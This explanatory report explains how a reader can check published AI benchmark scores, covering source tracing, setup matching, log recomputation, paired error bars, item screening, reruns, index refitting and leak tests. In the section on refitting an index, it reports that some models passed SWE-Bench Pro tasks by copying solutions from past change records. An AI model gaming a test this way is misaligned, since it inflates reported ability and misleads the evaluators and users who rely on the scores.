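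Surveys can measure AI incidents without relying on press reports. In a poll of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, which didn't cover China, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at organizations that already had them but didn't spread to more organizations. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only 8% of the sample, and companies that monitor their AI more closely will also find more incidents.

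## How a published figure can be checked

A reader who doubts a published score can start with checks that need only a web browser. Later checks require the model's individual answers, scores from many other models, or the money to rerun the test.

| Check | What it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the figure to its first publication | The cited sources | Lost units, changed meanings, withdrawn values |
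| Match model, version and settings | A record of the test setup | Gains that come from a new setup |
| Recompute the score | Logs or item-by-item grades | Grading errors, leads due to chance |
| Screen the items | Grades for dozens of models, then experts | Wrong keys, unclear questions, faulty graders |
| Rerun the test | The model, the questions and a budget | Lucky or selected results |
| Refit the index | Scores for every component | Results that depend on one test or weight |
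| Compare older and newer models of equal ability | Models from before and after the benchmark's release | Signs of leaked questions |

### Finding the original figure

Tracing a figure means following the citations back to whoever measured it. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article, reports that researchers examined thousands of benchmarks and that 5% could have serious flaws. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the paper it covers, examined nine benchmarks. The 5% seems to come from the paper's introduction, which cites an earlier estimate that about 5% of the questions in one benchmark, GSM8K, are invalid. The article apparently misreports this as a share of all benchmarks. It also reports that 84% of the flagged questions across the nine benchmarks had flaws, but in the paper 84% is the highest result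 for any single benchmark.

A source may have been revised since a figure was copied from it. In the first version of the price study, Zhu reported that the logarithm of quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 a year. Zhu later concluded that the drop in the final month came from a change of data source, and revised the figure to 0.51 in the current version.

Some figures can't be traced to a source: 16.8% of the 4,605 benchmark scores in Zhu's data have no attributed source. When a table is too large to check in full, a reader can check a sample of rows. Zhu compared 40 prices with their sources and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.5% by the 3/n rule for zero failures. None of the 40 came from the archived web pages that supply most of the prices, so the check doesn't show the error rate for prices from those pages.

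### Matching the setup

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the scaffold, tools, limits on text and dated changes that a reader needs to compare two setups. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who compared a January score with a March score would have mistaken part of that rise for progress in AI. Epoch AI retested key models and now shows only results from the new version by default.

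Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, but this matters much less. The omission would raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if the model solved all the other tasks and none of these. For GPT-5 mini, Epoch AI calculated from another leaderboard's results that the omission would lower the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Recomputing a score from logs

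Liu needed only a few days to find the errors on HAL and τ²-bench, because both projects publish their logs. Researchers can also use logs to answer questions that nobody had in mind during the test. METR (2026) took solutions from Epoch AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified that had passed the automatic tests and asked four maintainers whether they would accept them into their projects. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Their three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks, although METR found that pass rates on its sample were representative of the whole benchmark.

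Published code and logs don't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake, and running faulty code again reproduces the fault. Liu therefore proposes that leaderboards publish some extra information:

- The share of attempts that reached the grader. "30% correct, 51% graded" would have warned readers about HAL's Generalist agent.
- The ratio of the cost of all logged entries to the cost of top-level entries alone. A ratio of exactly two suggests double counting.
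- A label on every logged action to show whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it.
- The version of the grading software behind each score, with a before-and-after table whenever the maintainers regrade old results.
- A list of known errors inside the data archive, since people who have already downloaded the data may never see a notice on a website.

Liu estimates that each check takes a few lines of code. But Liu designed the checks around four known errors, so they might miss other kinds.

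### How certain a lead is

Item-by-item grades also help a reader judge whether a lead could be due to chance. Suppose that model A answers 172 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly (86.9%) and model B answers 164 (82.8%). A leads by 4 points. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.4 and 2.7 points, and if the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(2.4² + 2.7²) = 3.6 points

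The lead is only 1.1 times its standard error. The scores of two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in four.

Both models answered the same questions, however, and a hard question tends to defeat both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the luck they share. If ρ is the correlation between their grades, the formula becomes

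SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the lead. The uncertainty depends on how many questions only one of them gets right. Here are three sets of results that all give 86.9% and 82.8%:

| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −3.1 to 11.2 |
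| 17 | 9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | −1.0 to 9.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 7.4 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. A reader with just the two percentages can't tell which row applies, and should use the first formula unless there is good evidence of a correlation.

Asking each question several times also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller assumes that the questions vary widely in difficulty, and the thresholds would be lower for models that score around 85%. A 4-point lead is still hard to confirm on so few questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when random variation in the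 answers is larger than random variation from the choice of questions.

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions that share a passage, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones. The methods for correcting this are decades old, and *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that applies them to AI test results. The main obstacle to using them is getting the grades for individual questions.

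### Screening the questions

Given grades for many models, statistics can also pick out suspicious questions. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of using a model's average score to summarize its ability. They prove that if the average captures everything the grades reveal about ability, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the grades must follow the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory:

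P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance of getting any given question right. Models that get one question right should therefore do better on any other, so the correlation between two questions should never be negative.

A wrong answer key can produce a negative correlation between models' scores on a question and their overall benchmark scores. Suppose the right answer is B but the key lists C. Strong models choose B and are marked wrong, while weak models guess and sometimes choose C, so the question looks easier for weak models than for strong ones.

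Truong and colleagues tested three signs that a question may be flawed: a low average correlation with the other questions, a low value of a related coefficient that allows for chance, and a low correlation with the total score. They used the average correlation to rank the questions on nine benchmarks and gave the 50 most suspicious from each to reviewers, who included two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the reviewers confirmed the most flags, 42 of the 50 questions had real flaws.

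Some of the flaws were in the grading. For a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices in that format. Others were in the wording of prompts. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, used "bird" as slang for a woman and asked for a character based on a negative stereotype. Models that mistakenly wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

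Whether finding 42 faulty questions out of 50 is impressive depends on how common faulty questions are in the benchmark. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. At that rate, 50 questions drawn at random from GSM8K would include about 15 faulty ones.

They also had OpenAI's o1 review those 100 questions and reported a precision of 98%, meaning 98% of the questions it called invalid really were. This is hard to reconcile with the count of 30 invalid questions, because a single false alarm would reduce the precision to 97% at best (30/31). The 98% may be an average over several runs, or the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

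The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it requires results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because similar models make similar mistakes. The method can't detect a faulty question that every model fails, since the scores on that question don't vary. This is a serious gap for benchmarks as hard as FrontierMath. Yue and Vance's approach to MMLU fills part of it by looking for questions on which all the models give the same answer but that answer differs from the key.

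Screening can also flag sound questions, such as those that require a skill the strongest models lack. Experts therefore have to make the final decision, and they don't always agree. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended five months earlier as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of them faulty, while five software developers judged 249 faulty.

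The two reviews agreed on 74% of the tasks. Given how often each found faults, they would have agreed on 65% by chance. The "roughly 30 percent" in the headline lies between their estimates of 27% and 34%, and neither estimate includes any faults in the 445 tasks that the screen didn't flag.

### Rerunning the test

An independent rerun can catch problems that recomputation can't, such as a score a developer picked from many attempts. It can also be expensive. One run of fifty airline tasks on HAL cost about $75, but one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000.

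If a retest gives a different score from the published one, the two testers usually have to compare logs to find out why. Matching scores are more reassuring, but both testers may have used the same faulty answer key. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, it allowed for random error in its results but not for any bias in its methods.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to 0 so that repeated runs match more closely. Miller advises against this because it changes what the test measures. If a model gives the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time at normal settings, it may give that answer every time at a temperature of 0. The expected score on that question would rise from 0.6 to 1 without any gain in knowledge.

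### Refitting an index

For an index, a reader can remove one component and see whether the claim survives. If one model leads another by L points on a weighted mean, and by d points on a test with weight w, its lead without that test is

(L − w × d) / (1 − w)

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lead would fall to 0.7 points without HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index and on which Opus scores 4 points higher than Astra. It would rise to 1.9 points without Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 15% and on which Opus scores 4 points lower. Opus stays ahead in both cases, but the index scores are whole numbers, and rounding alone could account for most of a 1-point lead.

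Replacing a test can have a much larger effect. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 under the replacement test, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. A score that far from the others is a good reason to examine that component before relying on the total.

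The refit has to recalculate the claimed figure itself, because comparing rankings would not have shown the shift in Zhu's price trend.

### Testing for leaked questions

Zhu's test for leaks, which checks whether a benchmark is easier for newer models than for equally capable older ones, comes from exam design. Examiners use it to find questions that favor one group of students over another group of equal ability, an effect they call differential item functioning. A simple version for AI benchmarks adds a term to the curve that the ECI uses:

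ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D) + δ × N

N is 1 for models released after the benchmark and 0 for earlier ones. If δ is 0, equally capable models get the same score whether they were released before or after the benchmark. If δ is 0.5, a newer model scores 71% when an equally capable older one scores 60%.

Zhu planned to compare models from before and after each benchmark's release, but seven of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models came out before nearly every model in the data. So Zhu compared models by year of release instead, and adjusted for the way scores flatten near the maximum. This comparison is weaker evidence of a leak, because models from different years also differ in how companies trained them.

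The test is also partly circular, since the capability estimates come from the same benchmarks. If most of those benchmarks had leaked, the newer models' estimated capability would be too high, and a clean benchmark would look unusually hard for those models. The test can therefore show that a benchmark's results are inconsistent with the others, but not which benchmarks leaked.

### Auditing the whole argument

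Each of these checks covers one part of a claim. An argument-based audit, a method that the testing researcher Michael Kane developed, divides the path from a score to its use into four inferences and tests each one. Zhu applied it to the capability scale behind the price index:

| Inference | Question | Zhu's main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Do scores reflect the intended ability? | Most of the testable linking benchmarks worked differently for models from different years | Failed |
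| Generalization | Do results extend to other benchmarks? | Too few models had taken the same tests | Not established |
| Extrapolation | Does the scale agree with outside evidence? | Newer models rated higher; correlations of 0.93 with the ECI and 0.70 with Arena's ranking | Passed |
| Decision | Is the scale fit for use in a price index? | Estimates were most precise for the most capable models, the opposite of what Zhu expected | Passed |

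Zhu registered the inferences and their main tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick only favorable tests afterwards. But the inferences depend on each other, so a later pass can't make up for an earlier failure. The pass on extrapolation is also weak evidence. Zhu writes that almost any competent measure would have passed. The ECI is also not really independent evidence, because both scales use benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected. If leaked questions raised those scores, both scales would be wrong in the same way and still agree. In a stricter test, Zhu compared the scale with abilities estimated from individual answers on five benchmarks. The correlation reached 0.7 on three but only 0.1 on chess puzzles.

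Before testing the inferences, an auditor has to know exactly what the claim is. Besides asking whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend asking whether the evidence supports it directly or only through some further assumption. The answers determine how much evidence model A's 4-point lead requires:

- "A got more of these 198 questions right" requires only correct answer keys and grades.
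- "A is better at questions like these" also requires an item-by-item comparison and a check for leaks.
- "A is better at scientific reasoning" also requires evidence that the questions cover the main parts of scientific reasoning (content validity), that A does better on other tests of it too (convergent validity), and that the test measures more than factual knowledge (discriminant validity).
- "A will be more useful in our laboratory" requires evidence that the score predicts results in that kind of work (predictive validity).

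Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. For example, a laboratory that chose models only by GPQA score might neglect whether they can plan an experiment. The Oxford Internet Institute points readers to a checklist that accompanies Bean and colleagues' review for judging a benchmark's design before relying on it.

### Who checks benchmarks now

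Few readers can do all these checks themselves. Epoch AI presented a benchmark auditing initiative in its newsletter of October 8, 2026, and it publishes reviews of individual benchmarks. It now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%. Epoch AI is not neutral, since it makes its own benchmarks, but it did publish the 42% fault rate in one of them, FrontierMath.

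Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the screening study, told Stanford HAI that benchmark makers' reactions had been "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to maintaining their benchmarks continuously.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that publishers follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With every score, publishers would explain how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, outsiders can't recalculate old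 scores on the tasks that OpenAI found sound.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks too. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it had vetted them. An outsider can trace the 73.1% to OpenAI's announcement but can do little else to check it, and can't even calculate the standard error without knowing the number of tasks.

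An audit trail helps only if people keep it up to date. SWE-bench Verified began with an unusually thorough review by 93 software developers, with three people checking each task. Readers who relied on that review alone would have trusted a benchmark with dozens of broken tests. OpenAI began its later audit only after progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

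### Open records and leaked questions

Publishing more about a benchmark can make leaks worse. A list of a coding test's unstated requirements helps outsiders judge the test, but it also helps developers train models to pass it. SWE-bench Verified has little left to leak because its tasks and solutions are already public, but most FrontierMath problems are still private.

Several checks can be done without seeing the benchmark's questions. A table showing which questions each model got right, with the questions identified only by anonymous numbers, is enough to compare two models item by item or to screen for suspicious questions. Experts then need to read only the flagged questions, which they can do under a confidentiality agreement. The table still carries some risk, because a developer that has saved its model's multiple-choice answers and can match them to the grades learns which ones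 were right. Assigning the question numbers at random makes the matching harder.

HAL encrypts its logs but publishes a script that contains the passphrase. Programs that gather text for training therefore collect only encrypted data, while an auditor such as Liu can read everything. A developer could still decrypt the logs and train on them.
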